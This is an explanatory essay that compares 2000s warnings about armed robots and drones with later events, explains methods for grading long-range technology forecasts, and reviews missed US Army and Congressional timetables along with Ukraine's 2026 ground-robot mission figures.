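# How the 2000s warnings about armed robots and drones turned out

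## The warnings and the weapons they were about

Military robots are machines that do some of the work of war with no person on board. The best known are drones, which are aircraft flown by a remote pilot, software or both. Armies had experimented with such machines since the First World War, but they became ordinary equipment only after 2000, when the United States took thousands of them to Afghanistan and Iraq. During that decade a small group of roboticists, philosophers and arms-control researchers began to warn that armed robots would spread, choose their own targets, kill civilians, make war easier and develop faster than the law. A few of their colleagues instead expected that robots would one day fight more decently than soldiers do. Later wars, especially the one in Ukraine, have produced much evidence about both sets of predictions. Judging those predictions fairly requires knowing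 which weapons existed when they were made and which were only imagined.

### The machines of the 2000s

Much of the argument concerned one aircraft, the Predator. Its makers designed it for reconnaissance. It was 27 feet long, could stay up for about a day and cost $4.5 million, a fraction of the price of a fighter jet. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA and the US Air Force began flying it with Hellfire missiles. The defence analyst P. W. Singer wrote in *Military Robots and the Laws of War* (2009) that Predators hit some 115 targets in Afghanistan in the first year, and that the fleet grew from fewer than 10 aircraft in 2001 to about 180 in 2007. The Reaper, a larger successor that could carry up to fourteen Hellfires, joined the Predator in October 2007.

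Neither aircraft chose whom to kill. A Predator could fly itself to a set of GPS coordinates, but a remote operator, usually in Nevada, made "the final decision to release the missiles" (Lin, Bekey and Abney, *Autonomous Military Robotics*, 2008). Armed drones were atypical. The US military owned 5,331 drones by 2008, and the most popular model was the Raven, a four-pound camera plane that a soldier launched by throwing it.

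Ground robots were more numerous, and counts of them were less certain. The figure "more than 4,000 robots" recurs in the warnings of 2007 and 2008, though not always for the same place. The British roboticist Noel Sharkey gave it for Iraq alone, while Scientific American's *Robotics Prof Sees Threat in Military Robots* applied it to Iraq and Afghanistan together. Singer's count for Iraq was 150 at the end of 2004, 2,400 a year later and about 12,000 by the end of 2008. Rapid growth explains some of the differences, and nobody seems to have had a firm total.

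Most of the robots in that count were remote-controlled tools for disposing of roadside bombs, which caused about 40 percent of American troop deaths in Iraq. A soldier would drive a PackBot or a Talon, each small enough for one or two people to lift, up to a suspicious object, look at it through the robot's camera and take it apart with the robot's gripper.

One exception, SWORDS, caught the newspapers' attention. It was a Talon with a gun mount in place of its gripper, and a soldier aimed and fired the gun by radio or through a cable. The US Army sent three of them to Iraq in June 2007. Singer wrote that SWORDS had done street patrols, sniping and checkpoint duty, but Sharkey concluded in a later book chapter, *Killing Made Easy*, that as far as anyone could tell the three robots never went into action. He passed on an Army official's explanation that the gun had moved when it should not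 have. Sharkey's account is probably more reliable, because Singer gave no dates or incidents and Sharkey wrote when more of the programme's troubles were public.

Both men agreed that a simpler machine, the MARCBOT, had already killed people. It was a small $5,000 camera robot that soldiers used to look under cars. One American unit strapped anti-personnel mines to its MARCBOTs, drove them into alleys where insurgents lay in ambush and set off the mines.

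Another class of weapon, the loitering munition, matters most for what came later. It flies over an area until a target is found, then destroys itself in hitting it. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, was built to attack air defences. Its crew launched it towards a region where they expected enemy radars, and it circled there until one switched on, then dived into the source of the signal without anyone approving that particular target.

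### From remote control to autonomy

These machines differ in how much of an attack a person still carries out. The least autonomous, such as the Predator, are remotely controlled, and people find the target, decide to attack it and fire.

The middle level is terminal guidance, software that steers a weapon over the last stretch to its target, which a person has usually already picked. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, locks the missile's seeker onto a tank, fires and takes cover while the missile follows the tank by itself. Soldiers call such weapons "fire and forget". In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) thought they raised no ethical questions beyond those of other modern long-range weapons.

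The top category is the autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Harpy meets that definition, as does the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun on US Navy ships whose radar and computer detect an incoming missile, assess the threat and open fire. Samsung's SGR-A1, a sentry gun for the border zone between the two Koreas, had a setting that let it detect and fire on a person in the same way. The US Air Force was also developing LOCAAS, a small munition meant to search 33 square miles and identify missile launchers or armoured vehicles on its own.

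Weapons that could fire on their own therefore already existed in 2007, but their designers had kept target selection very simple. A radar can be identified by its signal, hardly anything except a missile approaches a warship at a missile's speed, and the SGR-A1's users presumed that anyone who entered the zone was an enemy. Lin and colleagues could still write at the end of 2008 that no fielded system had full autonomy "in a wide context". The warnings were about moving from these narrow settings to streets and villages, where most of the people a sensor detects are not targets.

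Writers on armed robots meant different things by "autonomous", and the differences are large enough to change what a claim predicts. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013), a look back at the debate, defined it as selecting and engaging targets without further human intervention, a test the Harpy meets. Lin and colleagues required a machine to operate in the real world without external control for extended periods. Sparrow's definition was much stronger, and the Harpy falls far short of it. He meant a system that acts for reasons, has something like beliefs and values of its own, and learns from experience, so that even its makers cannot fully predict it.

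Soldiers and engineers describe the same levels of autonomy by the human's role. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the machine proceeds unless a supervisor stops it. With a human "out of the loop", it proceeds regardless. The boundaries between these categories are blurry. Sharkey pointed out that a drone operator's role was sometimes just to decide very quickly whether to veto a strike, and he still counted that as "in the loop".

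Vocabulary is a smaller source of confusion. Lin and colleagues avoided "drone" because it had once implied an aircraft wholly under a pilot's control, and others wrote of "unmanned" or "uninhabited" vehicles. All of them meant what are now called drones and their equivalents on land and at sea.

### Two rules from the law of war

Two legal duties come up in nearly every one of these texts. Discrimination, which lawyers also call distinction, is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. It also protects soldiers who have surrendered or lie wounded, but a soldier asleep in barracks is still a lawful target. The governing treaty, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant, and treats anyone whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

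Proportionality applies after an attacker has found a lawful target. It forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Bombing an ammunition depot may be lawful even if a night watchman is likely to die, but flattening an occupied block of flats to kill one sniper is unlawful. There is no formula for weighing lives against military advantage, so a commander has to judge each case, and two honest commanders may disagree.

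The two rules require different abilities. Discrimination partly means seeing whether a man carries a rifle or a spade, but it also takes some understanding of what he intends. Proportionality requires an estimate of an attack's military value in a particular battle, which a camera can't provide.

### Who gave the warnings, and to whom

Two physicists, Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud, made the first call for a ban. In 2002 they asked for a "prohibition of autonomous 'killer robots'", according to E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots*. The call appeared in a chapter on the military risks of nanotechnology, in a book about that field's effects on society, and few soldiers or diplomats are likely to have seen it. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, came to the subject from speculation about the far future. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*,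 he had earlier told a nanotechnology conference that molecular manufacturing and artificial general intelligence would go beyond anything in the Pentagon's plans.

Altmann had spent 25 years in disarmament, working on matters such as sensors for checking that states keep to treaties. His main concern was stability between states, so he wanted limits on remote-controlled armed drones as well as a ban on autonomous ones. He set out that position in *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control* (Altmann, 2010), an interview for a volume that the Austrian defence ministry published. He spoke as an arms-control specialist, giving time frames and naming treaties, and said that one question about just-war theory was outside his expertise.

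Robert Sparrow, a philosopher in Australia, wrote "Killer Robots" for a journal of applied philosophy. Its only argument is that using a truly autonomous machine would be wrong because nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime it committed. Sparrow did not oppose military robots in general, though the title has led people to expect that he did. His *The Ethical Challenges of Military Robots* (Sparrow 2010), in the same Austrian series, said that using a Predator will often be a moral duty if the alternative is to put a soldier in danger. He also doubted that robots would necessarily kill more people than the weapons they replaced. He worried more that they would make wars easier to start, including by accident.

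Peter Asaro, an American philosopher who had written his dissertation on the history of cybernetics, also shifted in tone between audiences. According to the summary in Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Peter Mario Asaro*, he concluded in "How Just Could a Robot War Be?", a paper for philosophers of computing, that autonomous weapons were neither completely acceptable nor completely unacceptable under just-war theory. When the Austrian interviewer raised the idea of a ban in *Military Robots and Just War Theory*, Asaro (2010) answered that states should outlaw all autonomous lethal systems. The two statements are compatible, since someone can think a weapon defensible in a few cases and still want a treaty against it, but each on its own gives a different impression of his position.

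Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, wrote for the widest range of readers. British television viewers knew him as a judge on *Robot Wars*. In *Robot wars are a reality*, published in The Guardian in August 2007, he responded to the arrival of SWORDS in Iraq by warning that "we are sleepwalking into a brave new world" in which robots decide whom to kill. He thought a robot arms race might soon follow. In the Winter 2008 newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaigning group, he wrote that the arms race was already beginning, and he imagined a robot killing a child who held out her ice cream to share. In his academic chapter, he explained that cameras, sonar and lasers may show that something is a human being, "but not much else". He argued in all three pieces that robots cannot tell civilians from fighters,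 but he made the danger sound closer in some than in others. Only in the chapter did he report that the SWORDS robots had apparently never fought.

In 2009 Altmann, Asaro, Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The other authors had different purposes. Singer, then at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, wrote for policymakers and the general public. He believed that robots would "truly revolutionize warfare", and he gave about as much space to the hope of fewer mistakes as to the fear of killing at a comfortable distance. Patrick Lin, George Bekey and Keith Abney, of California Polytechnic State University, wrote their report for the Office of Naval Research, which funded it. They covered many risks, from malfunction to hacking, but said they wanted to guide research on military robots, not delay it. They were also struck that the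 Pentagon's main planning document for unmanned systems, published the year before, never used the word "ethics".

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, was the optimist of the group. Communications of the ACM reported that the US Army Research Office had given him $300,000 over three years for work that included software to keep a robot within the laws of war. His paper *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* starts from how badly people behave. In an Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and about a tenth admitted to mistreating them. Arkin argued that a robot feels neither fear nor a wish for revenge and has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. He expected robots eventually to have better sensors than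 human senses and to combine more information before shooting. He also thought a robot's presence might restrain the humans beside it if it reported what they did.

Arkin used stronger wording for specialists than for the public. In The New York Times' *A Soldier, Taking Orders From Its Ethical Judgment Center* (2008), he called better conduct by robots his "research hypothesis". In the academic article, he was "convinced that they can perform more ethically than human soldiers". But he also wrote there that it was too early to know whether the project would succeed, and he listed software that could tell a combatant from a noncombatant among the "daunting problems" still open.

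## How to grade a warning after the fact

Few of the warnings can be marked right or wrong as written. Sharkey's line about sleepwalking into a brave new world has no date, and Arkin's claim that robots can behave better than soldiers doesn't specify which robots, which soldiers or by when. Anyone grading these statements must first decide what they meant. Researchers who scored other collections of forecasts made such decisions so differently that their results range from 14 to 89 percent right.

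### From a sentence to a graded claim

A graded claim is one statement from a warning, worded so that later events can show it right or wrong. The grader starts with the author's exact words, because paraphrases tend to drift towards whatever happened later. The grader then writes down the year of publication, the year by which the author expected the event, and what would count as true, before looking up what happened.

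A prediction about exploration robots shows how this works. In 1949 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke expected "robot explorers dotted all over Mars" before "this story" was twice its present age. Holden Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, took the due date to be 1983 and listed the prediction as incorrect.

The four-part grade gives separate marks for what would happen, when, how much and from what cause. Each mark is 1 if the claim was right, 0.5 if it was partly right and 0 if it was wrong. Clarke gets 1 for what would happen, because robots have explored Mars, and 1 for when, because NASA's two Viking landers arrived in 1976. He gets 0 for how much, because two machines are not "dotted all over" a planet. He gave no cause in that sentence, and unstated parts get no mark. Someone who thinks an explorer has to move about might cut the timing mark to 0.5,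 because the first working rover did not arrive until 1997. Either way, the single verdict "incorrect" doesn't show that his main error was the number.

The mark for cause matters to anyone who would have acted on the warning. Suppose a writer predicted that guerrillas would buy armed drones from arms dealers, but the guerrillas built their own from hobby parts. The writer would have been right that guerrillas would get armed drones, but a government that had believed the warning would have policed the wrong trade.

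Some claims get "cannot yet be tested" instead of a number, either because their due date falls after December 2026 or because the public evidence is too thin. Thin evidence is common with weapons, because armies keep some results secret and exaggerate others.

A hedged warning such as "robots may one day do this" can never be proved wrong if read strictly. A practical approach is to grade whether the event happened and record the "may" as evidence of how sure the writer was. Without the hedge, a cautious writer would be judged too harshly if the event never happened and too generously if it did.

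### Which claims to grade

A claim qualifies if it was published between 2000 and 2010 and is specific enough to be proven wrong. Alarming and reassuring claims both count. The 2010 cutoff excludes views that people revised after seeing what happened in the 2010s, and it gives even the latest claims sixteen years to come true.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. An essay on long-range forecasting from Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker that Karnofsky helped to run, quotes a 1983 forecast that large corporate farms with absentee owners would "not account for a significant number of farms" by 2000. Nobody can tell whether that was right without knowing what the forecaster meant by "large" and "significant".

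A sampling rule also guards against choosing famous quotations. Open Philanthropy observed that people who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list a few old predictions that look prescient, while sceptics tend to list a few that failed badly. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, gave a typical list of failures in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past* (2019) before arguing against the sceptics. In one example, the president of IBM "is said to have predicted" a world market for about five computers, wording that suggests the quotation was repeated without a firm source. Anyone could likewise make the people who warned about robots look prescient or foolish by picking the right ten sentences. A sampling rule reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because somebody still has to decide which sentences are specific enough, and the texts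 that are easiest to find are the ones people kept citing.

A grader has to apply the same tests to official and hopeful forecasts, because there are good reasons to expect them to err. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, attributes optimism in US weapons buying partly to the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their own projects will take. It also blames a "can-do" military culture and programme managers who oversell their projects to get funding. A philosopher's warning that seems extreme on its own may seem fairly reasonable when compared with the Pentagon schedule that prompted it.

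About twenty claims is a small sample. If ten of twenty came true, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 27 to 73 percent. That range assumes the claims are independent, but they came from a handful of people who read one another's work, so the true range is probably wider.

### How earlier forecasts scored

The closest precedent is *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti, a colleague at the Army laboratory. It collected 81 statements about the technology of 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded the statements from 0 to 1, each grading only in fields they knew, and made 637 assessments in all. The mean grade was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and networks, averaged 0.87,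 while those about physical technologies, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65.

That is a good record for predictions made twenty or more years ahead, but it depends heavily on how Kott and Perconti set up the test. They dropped statements that were too vague, such as "growing role of information", and whole publications that gave no clear date. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so "it is possible, if research goes well" became "will be available by 2020". Some of the statements were fairly safe, such as the prediction that tanks would be no lighter than in the 1990s.

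Kott and Perconti's definition of success probably mattered most. They counted a technology as having arrived if anyone in any technologically developed country had tested a complete prototype, put it on sale or used it, even experimentally. This was sensible because they wanted to measure technological progress separately from politics, and armies often don't buy a weapon until a war forces them to. It is also the right definition for a laboratory deciding what research to fund. But most warnings about armed robots concern how widely armies would use them and what would happen to civilians, and a single prototype on a test range is very little evidence of either.

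Kott and Perconti also did not count what the forecasters had missed, an omission they called "perhaps a far more profound limitation" than any of the difficulties their graders had. Under their scoring, a forecaster who correctly predicted ten useful devices but missed the weapon that decided the next war would still get a perfect score.

The lowest figure comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year. The allowed error was 30 percent of the time between the forecast and its due date. According to Kott and Perconti, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts for the next ten years passed, but only 14 percent of those looking 11 or more years ahead did.

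The two tests can give opposite verdicts on one of Kott and Perconti's own statements, a magazine's 1996 prediction that by 2020 front-line troops would be able to use palm-sized drones to send back pictures. Thirty percent of the 24-year forecast period is about seven years, so Fye and colleagues would accept any date from 2013 to 2027. If troops had first used such a drone in 2010, Kott and Perconti would have given the prediction full marks, while Fye and colleagues would have recorded a failure. If it had first appeared in 2024, the verdicts would have been reversed.

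The success criterion therefore explains much of the gap between 14 and 76 percent, but the exact share can't be determined because the two teams graded different forecasts. Fye and colleagues' other results support this explanation. Forecasts drawn from experts had the largest number of events that eventually happened, but forecasts from quantitative methods were more accurate on timing. A strict date test can't fully explain the poor long-range result, though, because a 30 percent margin allows distant forecasts a larger error in years.

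Kott and Perconti's results also change with the definition of accuracy. Eighty-one percent of the statements earned at least half marks, and 89 percent pointed to a promising direction for research. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, written later for the NATO Defense College, Kott and Perconti (2025) put accuracy at "76% or better, depending on how an accurate forecast is defined".

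Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later separated the questions more carefully in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018), which extracted 769 forecasts from 16 documents and could verify 435 of them. Her team recorded whether an event had happened at all, how fully it had happened by the due date, and how many years early or late it was. These are close to the first three parts of the four-part grade. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because someone had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by 2010 did not. All the forecasts looked at least ten years ahead. Longer ones did no worse than shorter ones, and the dates were as likely to be too early as too late.

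In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright had eight experts rate the list, and they judged about 45 percent of the forecasts correct. A rating of "not yet" counted as a failure, so a forecast that was merely late got no credit. About 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with half or fewer in every other field. Albright suspected that this field was easier to predict because the falling cost of computing was already a visible trend in 1967. Fye and colleagues saw the same pattern for computers and robots, so three separate studies have now found forecasts about computing or information more accurate than the rest. An armed drone combines this more predictable kind of technology,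 in its camera, radio and software, with an airframe, a battery and an explosive, which belong to the less predictable fields.

Karnofsky chose his forecasters more carefully than most reviewers do. He wanted people who had thought about the future but were not famous for having been right, so he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score predictions in the non-fiction of Clarke, Isaac Asimov and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. On unambiguous predictions made at least 30 years ahead, Asimov was right 44 percent of the time, Clarke 47 percent and Heinlein 32 percent. The scorers also rated each prediction's difficulty by how far it departed from common opinion at the time. On the difficult ones, Clarke was right 58 percent of the time, while Heinlein got one of 17 right. Karnofsky judged the overall record to be "fine".

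Critics thought he had been too generous. The percentages leave out a category that combines ambiguous cases and near misses, and counting all of these as failures lowers the three rates to about 35, 40 and 28 percent. Critics also complained that Arb had given credit for statements too vague to be falsified. One doubted that the choice of authors was neutral, since a writer whose predictions had aged badly might never have become one of the Big Three.

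Other disputes depended on context. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come much sooner than fifty years, and Arb marked him wrong. A reader objected that Sputnik flew only eight years later. Arb replied that the passage was about an elderly aunt retiring to the Moon, so Heinlein must have meant travel for ordinary people. Arb's reading seems better, but a grader would need the whole passage to reach it.

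### Measuring confidence without probabilities

Forecasters can be graded on their calibration as well as on whether they were right. Calibration is how closely how sure they sound matches how often their forecasts come true. Forecasters who say "90 percent" are well calibrated if about nine in ten of those forecasts come true.

The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score, which penalises both mistakes and misplaced confidence. For each forecast, take the stated probability p, subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square the result. The score is the average of those squares:

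Brier score = mean of (p − outcome)²

A Brier score of zero is perfect, and lower is better. Suppose two forecasters make the same three claims, and two of the claims come true. The first forecaster gave each claim a probability of 0.9. Her penalty is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 for each of the two hits and (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 for the miss, so her average is 0.83 / 3, or 0.277. The second gave each claim 0.65. His penalties are 0.1225 for each hit and 0.4225 for the miss, which average 0.223. His score is better because 0.65 is close to the two-thirds of claims that came true. Someone who answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25 and also beat the first forecaster.

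Researchers can use this score when people state probabilities in advance. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, for example, applied it to 464 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The robot warnings of the 2000s gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate this score for them or strictly measure their calibration. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer likewise called a Brier score "inappropriate" for Asimov's predictions.

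Occasionally an author's wording implies a rough probability. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on their list of a hundred innovations. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether they meant something weaker, but they had added a second list of "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities of about 17 to 83 percent for the second list, so they must have put the first hundred above 83 percent. On this reading they were badly overconfident. Since 45 of the hundred came true, giving each one a probability of 0.9 produces a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than giving each one 0.5.

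The robot warnings rarely allow even that much, but a grader can still test whether they were well calibrated in a weaker sense. The grader can sort claims by the strength of their wording, with "will" and "inevitable" in one group and "may" and "could" in another, and see whether the firmer group came true more often. The difference in wording was useful to readers only if it did.

Even this comparison is rough, because wording partly reflects the audience. Arkin, for example, sounded surer in a journal than in a newspaper. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to score confidence, partly because he suspected that earlier norms discouraged writers from admitting uncertainty. He kept accuracy separate from overconfidence, which seems right, since someone who is correct about half of his surprising predictions is worth listening to even if he always sounds certain.

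### Warnings meant to prevent what they predict

Many of the robot warnings were conditional. The people who issued them wanted treaties, so they warned that something bad would happen unless governments acted. If governments do act and it never happens, the forecast looks false even though the warning may have been right. John Vanston, chairman of the consultancy Technology Futures, wrote that the best forecasts "are often never borne out" for this reason. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) likewise treats accuracy as desirable but "not necessarily required for a successful forecast".

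Both views of what forecasts are for are reasonable, but anyone whose alarm proved false could use them as an excuse. If states had banned armed drones in 2005 and no guerrilla group had ever flown one, that alone would not show whether the ban had worked or guerrillas had never been interested.

Grading has to start with whether anyone took the action the warning called for. If nobody did, the warning can be graded as an ordinary prediction. If governments acted and the event did not follow, the fair grade is "cannot yet be tested", unless a comparison, such as with a country that stayed outside a treaty, can show whether the action prevented the event or the warning was wrong. Anyone who credits the warning with preventing the harm should be able to name the measure and show that it took effect before the danger receded. If the event happened despite the action, the author still gets credit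 for predicting it, though the proposed remedy failed.

### Knowing how it turned out

Anyone grading these claims in 2026 knows about the war in Ukraine, which makes correct predictions look obvious and wrong ones look sillier than they were. In 1964 Clarke predicted that by 2000 people would be able to contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing their friends' location. Arb's scorers first rated this a difficult prediction, then downgraded it to one that had merely followed existing trends. Karnofsky disagreed. People who have carried mobile phones for decades are poorly placed to judge how difficult the prediction was, and, as Muehlhauser pointed out about Kahn and Wiener, nobody polled other experts at the time about what they expected.

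Hindsight also makes failures look avoidable. The Future Combat System was the US Army's failed plan for a networked force of vehicles and robots. Kott wrote in 2019 that "we should have predicted" in the 1990s that the technology for it was decades away. He may be right, but he wrote that after the programme had collapsed.

Graders with the same facts still disagree. When eight of Kott and Perconti's experts rated the forecast that a tank, gun or mortar would "operate unmanned", six gave it full marks, one gave 0.7 and one gave zero. Kott and Perconti settled such splits by choosing the prevailing view, with extra weight for the graders they thought most knowledgeable, rather than simply averaging the scores. All ten experts also worked for the US Army, and people who develop military technology may be inclined to think that it has arrived. AI graders can disagree with human ones too. When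 Spicer had an AI model regrade one of Asimov's articles, it gave the same score as Arb's human graders on seven of the ten predictions that both had found, and its scores were generally harsher until he adjusted his instructions.

Graders already know the outcome, so the best way to limit hindsight bias is to write down the test before looking at the evidence and publish it with the grade. If a strict and a lenient reading would give different grades, the grader should publish both. A reader who thinks "armed robot" should exclude remotely piloted drones, for instance, can then change that one choice and see which grades change.

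## Robot armies by 2010 and 2015: the official timetables

Claims with dates need the least interpretation, and most of the dates in the warnings came from the US government. Sharkey wrote in 2008 that Congress wanted one third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. Sparrow's "Killer Robots" opens with an Army project to build a "robot army" by 2012. Both were reporting government plans, so a missed date is mainly the planners' error, although the critics chose to repeat it.

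### What Congress asked for

The 2015 goal and a similar one for aircraft come from section 220 of the US defence act for fiscal 2001, whose text is in *HR 5408*. Congress wanted one third of the "operational deep strike force aircraft fleet" to be unmanned by 2010 and one third of "operational ground combat vehicles" by 2015. It defined both groups more narrowly than the phrases suggest. The deep-strike fleet meant the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft already planned for 2010, plus at least 30 unmanned aircraft able to get through working air defences. Ground combat vehicles meant only those bought through the Army's Future Combat Systems programme, so the thousands of tanks and troop carriers the Army already owned didn't count.

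The goals did not require autonomy either. Congress accepted any system that was "autonomous, semi-autonomous, or remotely controlled", as long as soldiers could recover it and use it again. Radio-controlled tanks with a soldier aiming every gun would have qualified. Sharkey mentioned none of this when he cited the goal in an article about robots deciding whom to kill, so readers could easily mistake it for a plan to make such robots a third of the Army's fighting vehicles.

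The dates were a way of putting pressure on the armed services, not forecasts. Congress ordered the Army to explain how it would replace its existing plan for Future Combat Systems with one "capable of meeting the goal", which suggests that the existing plan was not. It also reserved $100 million for demonstrations by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to Laird's *Evolving U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Unmanned Systems Research*, Congress asked in 2006 for an assessment of progress towards the 2015 goal. It then called for a policy of preferring unmanned systems, under which anyone developing a crewed system would have to certify that an unmanned one could not do the job.

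### The aircraft that did not arrive

In 2010 the deep-strike fleet had no unmanned aircraft. The Air Force had retired the F-117 two years earlier, which left about twenty B-2s, each with a crew of two.

The Pentagon had tried to build a suitable aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002) said that by 2012 the department would "probably be operating F-16-size UAVs" on combat missions, "possibly" including deep strikes. A later department roadmap listed a joint unmanned combat aircraft first among its goals. But the joint programme, J-UCAS, ended in 2006. In September 2007 a Military.com post, *UAVs (Follow Up)* (2007), discussed the programme's end alongside the 2010 goal. The Navy kept one of the designs, the X-47B, and landed it on an aircraft carrier in 2013, but later decided to buy an unmanned refuelling tanker instead of a strike aircraft.

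Predators and Reapers were regularly firing missiles by then, and might count as a partial success if judged leniently. But Congress had asked for aircraft that could operate within reach of enemy air defenses. Predators and Reapers were slow and easy to see on radar, so they worked where nobody could shoot them down.

The 2002 roadmap underestimated how many drones the US military would own. It counted just over 90 in the field and projected that the total would quadruple by 2010, but by 2008 the military owned roughly fourteen times the projected number. Many of these were Ravens, which the planners may not have meant to count. Even so, the roadmap gave much more attention to the jet that never entered service than to the small camera planes that soldiers ended up using.

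Some official forecasts can't be judged yet because they gave no date or a distant one. In 2006 the Pentagon's four-yearly strategic review said that 45 percent of future long-range bombers would be able to fly without a crew, but Knight Ridder's *Robots take on warrior roles* pointed out that it did not specify when. The Air Force's Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan, published in 2009, runs to 2047. It describes a gradual move from operators who control each aircraft to supervisors who monitor decisions made by software. Under the plan, political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions. Seventeen of the plan's 38 years have passed. The Air Force has dropped one early step, a successor to the Reaper called the MQ-X, but that is little evidence of whether the plan's goals for 2047 will be met.

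### The robot army

Future Combat Systems was the largest acquisition the US Army had ever planned, according to RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program*. The Congressional Research Service's *Army Future Combat System (FCS) "Spin-Outs" and Ground Combat Vehicle (GCV)* (2009) describes it as 14 manned and unmanned systems joined by a communications network. The Army wanted to replace its main battle tank with vehicles light enough to be carried by a C-130 transport plane.

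Sparrow thought "robot army" was a reasonable description, because many and perhaps all of the parts were supposed to be able to run without a crew. He credited the phrase to a newspaper story from March 2002. Several of his other sources on the programme were web pages he had read that August, so his picture of it was about five years old when his paper appeared. The programme's manager had assured him by email in 2002 that a person would approve any use of lethal force, so even its promoters were not proposing an army that chose its own targets.

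In October 2007 senators reported that the Army still believed current schedules would meet the 2015 goal, although the Senate Armed Services Committee warned that "significant technical challenges remain" (Battle Updates' *Unmanned Systems Update* (2007)). Eighteen months later the Defense Secretary, Robert Gates, cancelled the programme's crewed vehicles. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, recorded his reasons in a follow-up to its *Defense Acquisitions*. He saw unanswered questions about the design and thought the vehicles did not reflect what the Army had learned from close-quarters fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. A second GAO audit with the same main title, *Defense Acquisitions* (2010), attributes the programme's restructuring and eventual cancellation to concerns about its performance. Shephard Media's *Army cancels FCS program;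 transitions to broader networking effort* (2009) dates the formal cancellation to 23 June 2009. By then the Army had spent at least $19 billion.

The Army briefly kept the robots after cancelling the crewed vehicles. Keller, a trade-magazine editor, reported that summer that the Army would build what was left of the programme around unmanned ground vehicles, drones and networks. The new plan was to deliver equipment in two-year instalments and reach every combat brigade by 2025, according to the Lexington Institute's *Future Combat System*. The Army soon cancelled two of the first three technologies, one of them a small drone. In 2011 it also dropped an unmanned vehicle meant partly to deal with roadside bombs, and the navigation system that would have driven it.

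The Army missed Congress's goal of making a third of its combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. It never bought a fleet of combat vehicles through Future Combat Systems, and none of its other tanks and troop carriers in regular service that year was unmanned.

SWORDS, the gun-carrying Talon, was the closest the Army came to putting a robot soldier in a war zone. The plan to send armed robots to Iraq was public by January 2005, but the three machines took more than two years to get there, and no larger fleet followed. By Kott and Perconti's prototype standard, SWORDS alone would have been enough to count a forecast of armed ground robots as fully correct, but three machines that probably never fired at an enemy fell far short of a robot army.

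### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ground robots did eventually go to war in large numbers, about a decade after Congress's deadline and in a different army. Ukraine's defence minister counted more than 7,000 missions in January 2026, according to Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The monthly total then rose quickly, as ministry figures in UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast—and 203,000 Missions Prove It* show:

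| Month in 2026 | Supply and evacuation missions |
|---|---|
| January | 7,511 |
| May | 14,059 |
| August | 25,136 |
| November | 31,769 |
| All of January to November | 203,019 |

The November figure is more than a thousand missions a day. The robots take ammunition, food and water to the front and bring wounded soldiers back. Andriy Meskov, a soldier Reuters interviewed, left the battlefield on one after an aerial drone shattered his knee. Drones have made the roads so dangerous that evacuation takes more than three days on average, according to the chief doctor at his hospital.

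These numbers are more reliable than most wartime statistics because units log each mission in the army's battlefield software and staff at Brave1, a government technology agency, check the results. But missions also earn units credit for equipment under a scheme called ePoints, so soldiers have a reason to record every trip. Better record-keeping may explain part of the fourfold rise in ten months, but probably not all of it. The ministry's count also leaves out how many robots were destroyed on the way.

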